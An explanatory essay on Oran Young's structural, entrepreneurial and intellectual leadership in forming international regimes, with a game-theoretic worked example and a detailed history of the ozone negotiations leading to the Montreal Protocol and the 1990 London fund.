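# Structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership in forming international regimes, from ozone to AI

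## Three kinds of leadership in negotiating international regimes

An international regime is a set of rules, procedures and often organisations that states agree on to govern one issue. Well-known examples are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments lowered tariffs after the Second World War, and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Political scientists have long asked why governments agree on regimes for some problems but not for others that look much the same. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Oran Young (1991) argued that leadership is a critical part of the answer and distinguished three kinds. Structural leaders rely on material power, entrepreneurial leaders on brokering agreements, and intellectual leaders on ideas. Young wrote mainly about environmental and economic negotiations. The question of how regimes form has since come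 up over artificial intelligence, which governments have discussed at a series of summits since 2023 and more recently at the United Nations.

A regime is a body of rules and practices, with or without an organisation to look after it. Organisations, as Young pointed out in *Regime Theory Thirty Years On*, have offices, staff, budgets and legal personality. A regime is also more than a written text. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) used the phrase "dead letter regimes" for written rules that few parties expect the others to follow, and mentioned the many truces of the Bosnian war as an awkward example. In what they called a classic regime, clear violations are the exception, injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and violators do not deny that the rules exist.

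### Why states that would all gain often fail to agree

Sometimes the problem is that parties have an incentive to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties do better if both show restraint than if neither does, but each does best by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. With fishing limits, for example, every fleet gains if stocks recover, but each captain gains by landing slightly more than the quota. A regime for such a problem needs inspection and some penalty, or it will not last.

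But states also fail to agree on rules that nobody would want to break. Two neighbours may both want a common radio standard but each prefer its own. The difficulty lies entirely in choosing one, because neither has any reason to depart from it afterwards. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and Levy and colleagues noted that worries about compliance matter far less here. In either case, they found, it is not unusual for two decades or more to pass between the arrival of an issue and an agreement. Their examples include Antarctica and the northern fur seal.

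Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, modelled these talks as institutional bargaining, in which several parties seek near-unanimous agreement on lasting rules without knowing exactly how the rules will affect them. Each of these conditions affects what the negotiators can do.

Economists can draw a bargain between two people as a diagram in which each point is a possible deal, and then work out which points the two might settle on. Young remarked that one could in principle draw the same diagram for many parties, but that nobody could do anything useful with it. In a parliament, a large number of parties would try to form a majority. Treaty negotiators gain little from a majority, because a state that loses the vote can stay out, so they look for a package that everyone, or nearly everyone who matters, will accept.

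The parties also do not know in advance what such a package would look like. Negotiation theorists use the term "contract zone" for the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In textbook bargaining, the parties know the limits of this zone and dispute which deal within it to choose (distributive bargaining). Parties to institutional bargaining must float proposals and watch the reactions to find out whether a zone exists and whether a new combination of issues would enlarge it (integrative bargaining).

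The political scientist Stephen Krasner described cooperation among states as "life on the Pareto frontier", the frontier being the set of deals in which no party can do better without making another worse off. If states are already on that frontier, they only have to settle who gets what, which power will decide, and a clever mediator has nothing to add. Levy and colleagues thought this image was misleading while a regime is still forming, because the parties have not yet found the frontier. Andrew Moravcsik, another political scientist, later argued against Young that governments usually find it without help.

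Uncertainty about the future helps negotiators agree. Young borrowed the idea of a "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place in it they will hold. Negotiators know which country they represent, but not how a rule meant to last for forty years will affect that country in the thirtieth. A government unsure whether its fishing fleet will grow or shrink has some reason to want rules that are tolerable for both large and small fleets.

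Hard bargaining works against agreement. A delegation can threaten to walk out. It can promise its parliament never to concede a point and then tell the other parties that it cannot give way, a tactic the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in 1960. Or it can withhold its signature until it gets something in return, which gives it more leverage the closer the decision rule comes to unanimity. Each delegation also bargains with ministries, industries and legislators at home, who may reject the deal it brings back. All this uses up time and goodwill, and talks can collapse even when a deal would have left every party better off.

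### The dominant state and its critics

Before Young, the standard account was that states rely on one very powerful state to get past these obstacles. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He thought of stability as a public good, something that everyone enjoys whether or not they have helped to provide it. Small countries leave such goods to others, but large ones may not. Keohane (1982) explained in *The demand for international regimes* that an actor that is large relative to the group has more incentive both to provide a collective good itself and to organise the others to provide it.

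Political scientists generalized this into the theory of hegemonic stability, according to which the international economy is open and orderly when a dominant state (a hegemon) upholds it and drifts into disorder when that state declines. The theory was based mainly on two cases, British dominance in the decades before 1900 and American dominance in the years around and after the Second World War.

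Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two theories that share that name. In the benevolent version, the hegemon provides the public good by itself and smaller states free-ride. In the coercive version, it makes them contribute, and they may not come out ahead. Both versions assume that the issue is a public good, which restricts the theory to a limited range of problems, and that states cannot act together unless a hegemon makes them. Snidal thought the second assumption was probably false. He used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the group as a whole better off and the benefits more fairly shared. The intuition is that when power spreads from one state to a few middling ones, each may have enough at stake to do its part.

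In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane granted that cooperation is very hard to organise but saw no need to conclude, as hegemonic stability theory does, that it must fail once the hegemon weakens. His best evidence was the trade regime. America's economic lead shrank from the 1970s on, yet GATT survived two rounds of economic crisis without a return to general protectionism. Keohane argued that states keep a working regime because it is useful to them. Members know better what to expect from one another, negotiate new deals more easily, get information they would otherwise lack, and meet often enough to care about their reputations.

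That explains why regimes last better than it explains how they begin, since none of these benefits exists until the regime does. In 1995 Levy and colleagues reported that case studies gave little support to the claim that a dominant state is needed to create regimes, though they did not conclude that power is unimportant. Another explanation of how regimes form was still needed.

Young proposed to "bring the individual back in" to the study of negotiations. A hegemon's size changes little from year to year, so it cannot by itself explain why talks succeed in one year after failing in another. A powerful state may also leave its power unused, as Kindleberger complained the United States did around 1930. Someone has to use that power to make an offer or a threat about a particular text at a particular meeting. Where no state is strong enough to impose its terms, someone still has to write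 terms that the others will sign.

### Structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership

Structural leadership means turning material resources, such as markets, money or technology, into influence over what others accept in a negotiation. These resources belong to a state, so a structural leader acts on a state's behalf, as a minister or as a chief negotiator like Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in the ozone talks. Structural leaders usually use threats and promises. A government may threaten to close its market to countries that stay outside a treaty, or offer to pay part of their costs if they join.

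To lead, a state must turn its resources into influence over the negotiations, and this can fail in several ways. Other delegations may not believe a threat, particularly if carrying it out would hurt the state that makes it. Strength in one field may count for little in another; a large navy, for example, is not much help in a dispute about refrigerants. States under pressure can form a blocking coalition. A negotiator from a weaker country whose domestic law forbids concessions sometimes gets more than a negotiator from a stronger country who is free to make them.

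Entrepreneurial leadership is the use of negotiating skill to frame issues, invent options and put together a deal that the parties can accept. A leader of this kind, or broker, may succeed with hardly any resources. Young had already described political leaders as entrepreneurs in a 1971 book with Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Brokers may be the heads of international bodies, such as Mostafa Tolba of the UN Environment Programme, or diplomats from small countries, such as Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the final stage of the UN conference on the law of the sea. They draft the single text that everybody works on, link a concession on one issue to a gain on another, and talk to delegations that will not talk to each other. Later authors have counted governments as brokers too.

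A broker cannot create a contract zone where none exists. If one party loses under every possible draft, the broker's skill will only delay the parties in finding that out. Brokerage also fails when delegations come to suspect the broker of working for one side, or when the deal satisfies the negotiators but not the legislators who have to ratify it.

Intellectual leaders produce and spread ideas or knowledge that change how the parties understand the problem and its solutions. They can be scientists, economists or officials who are good at synthesis, and they need not attend a negotiation. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who first chaired the UN's climate science panel, was both scientist and organiser. Intellectual leadership tends to be slow. Young cited Richard Cooper's history of international cooperation in public health, where nineteenth-century governments quarrelled for decades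 over quarantine rules while their doctors disagreed about how cholera spread.

Ideas may also be less independent than they look, because interested parties pay for research and promote the conclusions that suit them. Young acknowledged the dispute about this and took a middle position, arguing that interested parties try to control ideas but that ideas often have an independent influence. Scholars often look beyond single thinkers to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Levy and colleagues judged that arguments about such networks needed much more work before anyone could test them properly.

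Structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership correspond to power, interests and knowledge, which scholars had for years treated as rival explanations of regimes. Each kind of leadership is a way of exerting influence, and one person may use more than one. A scientist who chairs a conference may persuade delegates of a risk and also bargain with them over clauses.

Young considered adding charismatic leadership, familiar from domestic politics, in which someone imposes a vision on followers by force of personality. He rejected it in a footnote because he saw no evidence that it played a significant part in bargaining between states. The setting supports his view, since delegates work under instructions and must justify their votes to ministries that did not hear the speeches. Later authors added a different fourth kind, leadership by example, in which a state accepts the burden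 of acting first to show that a policy is workable and encourage others to follow.

He was more insistent that the three kinds of leadership work in combination. In *Political leadership and regime formation* he argued that much of the real work happens through the interplay between leaders of different types, and he made studying it a high priority. Pressure from a strong state may bring others to the negotiations without settling what the agreement should say. A broker can draft the terms, but only once the parties believe that there is a problem. He observed that the Americans prevailed in the ozone talks partly because the scientific case was gaining ground in Germany, which weakened its common front with Britain and France.

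### A worked example

An invented case with two states, A and B, shows what each kind of leadership changes. A pollutant drifts across their border. Controls would cost each state 4 units and work only if both adopt them, in which case each government expects a benefit of 3 units. Signing a treaty would leave each state worse off by 1 unit. Neither signs, and no mediator could persuade them to, because the contract zone, the set of agreements both would prefer to no treaty, is empty.

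Then researchers show that the pollutant does twice as much harm as anyone had thought. The expected benefit rises to 6 for each state, or 12 together. At a total cost of 8, the two states would now have a joint net gain of 4. This is intellectual leadership because the research has made a treaty worth having without anyone offering or threatening anything.

The two states still have no treaty. A's draft sets a timetable that suits A's factories and shifts a unit of cost to B, so that A would gain 3 and B would gain 1. B's draft does the reverse. Both states would be better off under either draft than with no treaty, but each government holds out for its own, hoping the other will tire first. While they wait, both get nothing. A broker then proposes taking the starting date from one draft and the exemptions from the other, which brings the costs back to 4 each and the gains to 2 each, and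 both sign. Finding such a package takes skill because real negotiators don't have exact figures like these, only rough guesses about their own costs and worse ones about the other side's.

Now suppose that the research convinces only A. B still expects a benefit of 3, and so a loss of 1 from signing. A announces a trade penalty that will cost B 2 if it stays out. B signs because it would rather lose 1 than 2. A has used structural leadership to make refusal worse for B, without changing B's view of the pollutant.

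| Situation | A's result if both sign | B's result if both sign | B's result if it refuses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect a benefit of 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Neither signs |
| Both expect 6, A's draft | 3 | 1 | 0 | B holds out for its own draft |
| Both expect 6, B's draft | 1 | 3 | 0 | A holds out for its own draft |
| Both expect 6, broker's package | 2 | 2 | 0 | Both sign |
| Only A expects 6, no penalty | 2 | −1 | 0 | B refuses |
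| Only A expects 6, penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | B signs |

The penalty works only if it exceeds 1 and B believes in it. It also leaves B worse off than before anyone proposed a treaty, which gives B good reason to comply slowly afterwards. A could instead use its resources to pay B. Since A gains 2 from the treaty and B loses 1, any payment of more than 1 and less than 2 would leave both better off. At 1.5, each gains 0.5.

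Cheating becomes tempting once we drop the assumption that the controls are useless unless both states adopt them. Suppose half of each state's benefit of 6 comes from its own controls and half from its neighbour's. A state that signs the broker's package but quietly does nothing saves 4 in costs and loses 3 in benefits. If its neighbour complies, it ends with 3 instead of the 2 it would get by complying too. If both cheat, both end with nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a reliable penalty of 2 for cheating would remove the temptation.

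### Leadership at different stages

In real cases the figures are missing, so it is much harder to tell whether a leader made a difference. Levy and colleagues wrote that in virtually every successful case one or more individuals had provided leadership at a turning point. This is weaker evidence for the importance of leadership than it sounds, because a historian studying a successful negotiation will nearly always find somebody who did something important, and failed negotiations have had gifted people in them too. Outside events can also matter more than any negotiator. The First World War interrupted talks on the Arctic islands of Svalbard for six years, and the regime that states created in 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. A claim of leadership therefore needs a comparison with what the parties would probably have agreed to otherwise. Young suggested looking for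 differences in whether the parties reach an agreement, when they reach it, and what its terms are.

The answer may also depend on how far the process has gone. In 1994 Young divided regime formation into three stages in *International Regime Initiation*, one of a group of short essays that Sprinz introduced in *Editorial Overview*. During agenda formation, an issue emerges, is framed and becomes a priority for governments. Institutional choice then lasts until the parties agree on terms. Implementation, which Young and his co-authors soon renamed operationalisation, covers everything needed to put the agreement into practice, from domestic laws to a secretariat and its budget.

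Young claimed only that intellectual leadership is particularly prominent while the agenda is forming, and that entrepreneurial leadership is more important when the parties choose their institutions. Levy and colleagues repeated this almost word for word a year later. None of them assigned structural leadership to a stage. Both texts give cases, on air pollution and deforestation, where powerful states got further by helping weaker ones carry out the rules than by threatening them. These cases count against assigning structural leadership to the last stage, even though that is when somebody has to make reluctant states comply. Help might also do more than a second penalty for a member like State B in the example, which was pushed into a treaty that leaves it worse off.

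Young (1998) organised *Creating Regimes* around the stages, now called agenda formation, negotiation and operationalisation. He argued that each has its own political dynamics, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the next. His cases were two Arctic arrangements of the early 1990s: the Arctic Environmental Protection Strategy, which Finland initiated, and the Barents Euro-Arctic Region, which Norway initiated. Both rest on legally non-binding declarations and consist largely of joint programmes. They are better suited to studying how issues get onto an agenda than to testing structural leadership, since a powerful state has less to enforce when agreements are not binding.

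Evidence from the climate talks, a harder negotiation, fits the pairing only in part. *Leadership and climate talks* (2013) reports that individuals had plenty of room for intellectual leadership and brokerage early on, because states had not yet taken much interest. Once governments were negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol, traditional bargaining between states became prominent. Key officials still brokered effectively, but they needed the cooperation of the important states.

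## The ozone treaties, 1974–1990: power, brokerage and science together

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs served as refrigerants, aerosol propellants, solvents and blowing agents for foam. They were popular because they react with almost nothing, but this also means they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Since ozone screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

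Molina and Rowland had only a hypothesis, as nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but they brought a new problem to governments' attention, as intellectual leaders do while an agenda is forming. At the congressional hearings that followed, a representative of DuPont, the largest producer, promised that the company would stop making CFCs if the theory proved right. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from non-essential aerosols, and some Nordic countries took similar steps. Smith (2010), in *Climate Change Negotiations*, listed this early action among the reasons for the later treaty's success. Its influence as an example was limited, however, since most countries were still filling spray cans with CFCs eight years later.

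### The Vienna Convention of 1985

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian biologist, ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) from 1976 to 1992. He had a doctorate from Imperial College London, had published more than a hundred papers and had served as Egypt's minister of science. IISD's *Dr. Mostafa Tolba* (2016), an obituary by a former member of his staff, reports Tolba's explanation that he spoke to ministers as a scientist and to scientists as a minister, and could push both because neither group understood the other's language. In 1982 he urged governments to act before observations had settled whether the theory was right. He liked what he called a "start and strengthen" treaty, in which the parties first accept modest duties, then tighten them once they have learned how to meet them.

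According to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the talks, UNEP's governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, and the first specific proposal to control CFCs came in 1983. Over the next two years American delegates pressed for a general ban on aerosol uses of CFCs. This would have required little of the United States, which already had such a ban, and the other delegations did not accept it. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research, monitoring and exchange of information, but not to any cuts.

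At the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution authorising UNEP to hold a workshop on the science and the costs and effects of controls, and then to reopen negotiations on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were lukewarm. According to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the memoir of the American negotiator Richard Benedick, it passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands and pressure from Tolba. Although the convention's sponsors had failed to secure controls, a powerful state and a broker had together secured a target date for negotiating them.

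### The American proposal and the first two rounds

The workshops of 1986 covered economics and methods of control as well as chemistry, and experts could discuss these before anyone had to defend a national position. That year UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization also published a major scientific assessment. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the main American industry group, opposed all controls until September 1986, when it accepted that governments should consider a global limit on the growth of production capacity, a much weaker measure than a freeze.

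In November the State Department approved negotiating instructions, known as Circular 175, which Benedick later attached to the briefing *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). He was to seek an early freeze on emissions, then cuts in steps, perhaps as deep as 95%, until only uses without a substitute remained. He was also to seek regular scientific reviews that could change the schedule. American officials were no longer seeking an aerosol ban.

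They were also under legal pressure. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the agency and obtained a court-ordered timetable for a decision. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a petition by the lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the EPA to plan for action long before the science was certain. If the talks failed, the United States might have to regulate alone, and its companies would face costs that foreign competitors did not.

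Negotiators met in Geneva in December 1986. UNEP had expected 55 governments, but 25 came. The American delegates complained in their report home, *UNEP Negotiations on Protocol to Protect Ozone Layer* (U.S. Embassy in France, 1986), that UNEP had not handed out the American and Canadian drafts until the second day. They also noted that the European Community (EC), Japan and the Soviet Union seemed ready to change their positions, though nobody knew by how much.

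In Vienna in February, the Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang, drafted an article with a freeze, a cut of 10 to 50% by an unspecified date, and reviews. He put the percentages in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. The European Commission's delegate later said this draft had greatly helped the EC rethink its position. That month John Whitehead, the American deputy secretary of state, met Tolba and urged him to take an active part himself.

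### What the scientists had settled by 1987

European and American experts had left the Vienna meeting with quite different forecasts of ozone loss, and Tolba feared that governments would use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing. In April UNEP brought the main modelling groups together at Würzburg in West Germany, where each ran the same nine control scenarios through its own model. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) shows that the models mostly differed from one another by less than the margin of error in each. They predicted that a worldwide freeze on CFC emissions would hold ozone loss below 2% by 2050. Controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, would probably not be enough.

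Scientists at the next negotiating session also agreed on a common unit, the ozone-depleting potential, which is roughly the damage done by a kilogram of a chemical compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Multiplying each chemical's potential by its 1985 production shows how much it contributed to the predicted depletion. Producers made 780 million kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which both had a potential of 1 and accounted for about 70% of the depletion. They made only about 20 million kilograms of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, but the two main halons had potentials of 10 and 3. Halons therefore accounted for roughly 12%, as much as 160 million kilograms of CFC-113, a solvent used to clean computer chips. The common unit let negotiators limit the combined total for a group of chemicals and leave each country to choose which to cut first. Tolba called the decision to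 treat the substances in combination a major advance.

Much of the science was still uncertain. British scientists had reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had established the cause. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wrote in testimony he drafted for the Senate in May 1987 that decisions so far had assumed too little was known to blame CFCs for the Antarctic hole or to draw global lessons from it, although early evidence from an expedition pointed to chlorine (White House folder *330*, Reagan Library, 2024). The forecasts also depended on how fast methane and carbon dioxide would increase. An EPA official thought they underestimated growth in halons and in developing countries, and European manufacturers also questioned the growth rates. West Germany's delegate conceded that science had not strictly proved a link between CFCs and harm to health, but he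 wanted severe restrictions anyway because proof would probably come too late to be useful.

In draft figures in the same folder, the EPA projected that without controls there would be 105 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. A global freeze would prevent 92 million of them and halving world production would prevent 97 million, so most of the benefit came from the freeze. Every country was unlikely to obey a freeze, and deeper cuts by some could make up for growth elsewhere. But the scientists had given governments much better grounds for having a treaty than for choosing between cuts of 20% and 95%.

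### Geneva, April 1987

Experts from 33 countries met in Geneva from 27 to 30 April. Tolba, taking part in person for the first time, opened with his own proposal. Countries would freeze production and use in 1990, then cut production by 20 percentage points every two years until it reached zero in 2000. Scientists would review the schedule every four years.

The Americans repeated their call for a freeze that included halons, followed by scheduled cuts to near elimination. Their private instructions, in the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), allowed them to explore anything between the European figure and their own, but not to agree to final terms. The EC offered a freeze within two years of the treaty taking effect, then an automatic 20% cut, followed only by reviews. Its delegate argued that a stricter text would be pointless if major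 producers refused to sign it. Japan and the Soviet Union also wanted a modest start. Switzerland proposed a 50% cut within five years, and Norway and Sweden preferred something like Tolba's plan.

Lang had to leave after the second day. Tolba was by then leading the consultations on control measures, and he moved them into a much smaller room. *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte, 1987), a memo from the assistant secretary of state responsible for the talks, lists those present as the heads of delegation of the United States, Britain, Denmark, Belgium, the European Commission, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union and Japan. Tolba was the only person there from a developing country.

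They came out with a draft on 30 April. Each party would freeze its CFCs at 1986 levels within two years of entry into force and cut them by 20% within four. Tolba offered two options for a further 30% cut. It would come either after six years if a majority of the parties voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it.

The voting rule mattered more than the two-year difference in timing. A government that opposed the cut could block it under the majority rule by keeping the others from forming a majority, but under the automatic rule it needed two-thirds of the parties on its side. The EC and Japan preferred the majority vote, while Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand preferred the automatic cut. Companies would get more time under the automatic cut, so each option offered something to the side that opposed it. Finding such trades is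 the role of entrepreneurial leaders. Tolba also left both options in the text, so nobody had to give way in Geneva.

Nobody formally accepted the draft. Negroponte reported that Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. They generally agreed, though, that the eventual treaty would probably look much like it. The documents differ on who wrote the draft. The heading on the copy in the White House folder credits the small group of delegation heads, but UNEP's report a week later presents the same articles as a text that Tolba had prepared after consulting them. The later wording may have made it easier for delegations to take the draft home without having to defend it as their own.

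Negotiating in a small group had drawbacks. Ghana's delegate complained that very few experts from developing countries were taking part. Colombia approved the report only with reservations because its delegates had received no working papers in Spanish. Tolba promised to improve translation and asked developing countries to attend in greater numbers.

### How close Washington came to abandoning its position

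Days before the Geneva session, Negroponte told a superior in *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that lower-level staff at the budget office, the Commerce and Interior departments and the White House policy office wanted to accept the European offer of a 20% cut and drop the deeper cuts. He asked the superior to telephone their chiefs. An alternative plan, the National Security Council's *U.S. Negotiating Strategy for UNEP Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, kept an automatic 20% cut but made the later steps "up to" 50% and then "up to" 95%, subject to science. The words "up to" would have allowed those later steps to include no further cuts.

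The delegation left with its flexible mandate intact, but the dispute worsened after Tolba's draft arrived. Cabinet members on the Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May and could not agree. Benedick reported that the Interior Department and the White House science office wanted even the 20% cut to depend on a vote and opposed anything beyond it. The budget office, Commerce and Energy questioned an automatic second cut. The council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* included an attempt to remove the second cut among the options.

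Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese on 1 June to defend the existing position. He warned of lost credibility abroad and a backlash at home if the administration retreated. He argued that Congress or the courts might then impose controls on American companies alone, the worst outcome for them. Senators had bills ready for cuts of up to 95%. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging negotiators to seek a prompt automatic cut of at least half.

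President Reagan settled the matter on 25 June, four days before the next talks. His instructions, issued by the White House (1987), called for a freeze that covered halons, an automatic 20% cut after four years and another automatic 30% after about eight. In effect, he chose the second of Tolba's options for the CFC cuts. He also told the delegation that it need not seek credit for the 1978 aerosol ban. Cuts were measured from 1986, so the United States got no credit for having acted early.

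This episode complicates any account in which a strong state simply imposes its terms. American pressure depended on a position that several American agencies wanted to drop, and Tolba's draft helped those who wanted to keep it. In May, Negroponte had already pointed out that the press was treating the draft as a tentative accord and that departing from it would be politically damaging. Benedick added that West Germany and Japan were asking whether the United States had changed its mind. Much of Benedick's brokerage took place in Washington, where he had more than a year to guide the position through the agencies. Smith, a senior official in the same bureau, thought that having this time was important.

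### From Brussels to Montreal

Tolba's group met again in Brussels at the end of June, now with New Zealand as well. In July the State Department (1987) told the White House that the European Commission's spokesman had resisted compromise, encouraging Japan and the Soviet Union to do the same. Belgium and Denmark, formally part of the European delegation, were privately supporting the Americans. UNEP's new draft included nearly everything Reagan had asked for, but the three largest objectors had not endorsed the 30% cut, the limits on halons or some of the trade rules.

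The EC and the Americans also disagreed about what to limit. The EC wanted to limit production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, told ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy, that European companies exported about 40% of what they made. He explained that under a production limit they could meet demand at home by exporting less, leaving customers elsewhere short.

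Reinstein recalled working out a compromise with a friend from the Commission over dinner and beer in Geneva. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, with some room for companies to close inefficient plants and make up the lost output elsewhere. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it, and then both promised to take the idea home. UNEP's report of the April session partly supports this account, since it describes a revised formula based on proposals from Sweden and the EC. The EPA objected to the compromise until the final week in Montreal, when Reinstein pushed it through.

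The Americans used the trade article to turn their market into leverage. Parties would stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, then stop importing products that contained them, and would study whether to restrict products made with them, such as electronics. Reinstein gave the example of Korean refrigerators. Substitutes were more expensive and at first less efficient, so a manufacturer that stayed outside and kept using CFCs could undercut American companies unless it lost access to their market. Each new party closed another market to countries outside the treaty, raising the cost of staying out. A lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised that the treaty's purpose could fall under the exception for protecting health, but warned that a longer list of goods would make a challenge more likely.

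The Europeans were more partners in this threat than targets of it. In December they had wanted only to study trade measures, but by April they were proposing a ban on CFC imports from outsiders. The United States could press the EC in a different way, by threatening to act alone or with a few like-minded countries. Thomas wrote in his draft testimony that any such measures should give "maximum leverage" over others. American officials also believed that acting alone would hurt their own industry, so the threat was believable mainly because a court and Congress might force the administration to act.

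Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* (Sofaer and Negroponte, 1987) summarises the final terms, which the table compares with the earlier positions.

| Position | Freeze at 1986 levels | Cuts | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1986 | As soon as possible | In steps, perhaps up to 95% | Main CFCs and halons |
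| EC, April 1987 | Within 2 years of entry into force | 20%, then only reviews | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
| Tolba's opening proposal, April 1987 | 1990 | 20 points every two years, to zero in 2000 | CFCs and halons |
| Tolba's draft, 30 April 1987 | Within 2 years of entry into force | 20% after 4 years; another 30% after 6 or 8 | Three CFCs, with two more in brackets |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | From the seventh month after entry into force | 20% by 1994, 50% by 1999 | Five CFCs; freeze on halons after 3 years |

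In Montreal the governments kept the percentages in Tolba's draft but changed his timetable. The treaty entered into force in January 1989, so his draft would have brought the freeze in 1991, the first cut in 1993 and the second in 1995 or 1997. The governments agreed to start sooner and cover more chemicals, but gave industry at least two more years for the second cut.

The Montreal Protocol also accommodated particular countries. The Soviet Union could add the output of plants already in its five-year plan to its 1986 baseline. Developing countries with low consumption of the controlled chemicals could delay compliance by ten years. The treaty would enter into force only after eleven countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The United States and the EC each consumed about 30% of the total, so if either had stayed out, countries with nearly all the remaining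 consumption would have had to ratify.

### The London fund

By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, their treaty was plainly too weak. Tolba (1990), in *Statement by Mostafa K. Tolba*, told them that the ozone layer had already lost 3% and that halving CFC production would not save it. Smith, who led the American delegation in London, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that the negotiators worked from a report by more than 500 scientists and other experts. The parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely, which Tolba had unsuccessfully asked for in Geneva three years earlier.

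Sixty parties accounted for more than 90% of world production and consumption. But 100 UN members had still not ratified, including India and China, which together had over a third of the world's people. Tolba said that the ozone layer was not a priority for people who lacked clean water, housing or schools. The trade article was a serious threat to a country like South Korea, which hoped to export refrigerators, but less of a threat to countries that could expect to sell most of theirs at home.

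So the richer parties set up a multilateral fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would incur by complying, and made arrangements for sharing technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, pledged £10 million, rising to £15 million, and Tolba used her pledge to press the other ministers. This was structural leadership by payment, and unlike a trade ban it could leave both sides better off. Developing countries had more bargaining power here than in Montreal, because India and China were growing rapidly and, if they stayed outside the treaty, could have undone much of what the others had achieved.

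### Power, brokerage, science or business

American power explains a good deal. The sequence of a freeze, cuts and reviews came from the American proposal of December 1986, and officials in West Germany and Japan said that American diplomatic approaches had made them reconsider. Shultz and Benedick both described the emerging agreement as largely on American terms, but they were defending it against colleagues who wanted to weaken it and had good reason to call it an American success. The United States was about as powerful in 1985, when it obtained no controls, and the 50% cut it obtained in 1987 was closer to the European offer than to its own long-term goal. Power probably accounts for the second cut, of 30%, because it is hard to see who else would have moved the EC beyond 20%.

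Tolba's contribution is clearest in the April draft. Two rounds without him had produced bracketed figures from 10 to 50%, and within four days he had a schedule that the main producers were willing to take home. Lang had already written the outline, and trade officials worked out what to measure, so the many tributes that call Tolba the treaty's architect seem too generous. He mainly affected the timing and the particular terms. A slower process might still have led to a treaty, but perhaps not by September, and the American position might not have lasted another year of argument between agencies.

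Tolba also risked appearing partial when he openly called for zero production by 2000 and then drafted the compromise himself. A study group that included Benedick, Lang and Young warned that a secretariat that takes an active part in a negotiation may no longer seem impartial (conclusions edited by Spector, 1992, in *International Environmental Negotiation*). Delegations seem to have tolerated his doing both because his draft was far milder than his own proposal.

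Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave the leading role to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. In his account, they gathered information, shared it with governments and companies, and helped them form policy. They had most influence through the United States and DuPont, whose changes of position altered the situation for everyone else. Documents from 1987 support him on the need for controls. Shultz attributed the growing consensus largely to research by American government scientists, and the Würzburg results removed an argument for delay. But no one could derive the 50% cut from the models alone, and according to *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), part of a history of the regime, major changes in scientific understanding came only after the protocol.

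Haas's explanation is also hard to separate from the others. His list of members, as given in *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland and Molina, but also Negroponte and Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If Benedick belongs to the community, every concession he won is evidence both of its influence and of American power. A stricter test would look for scientists who changed the position of a government they did not work for. The Würzburg meeting comes close, but UNEP arranged it, so it is also evidence of brokerage.

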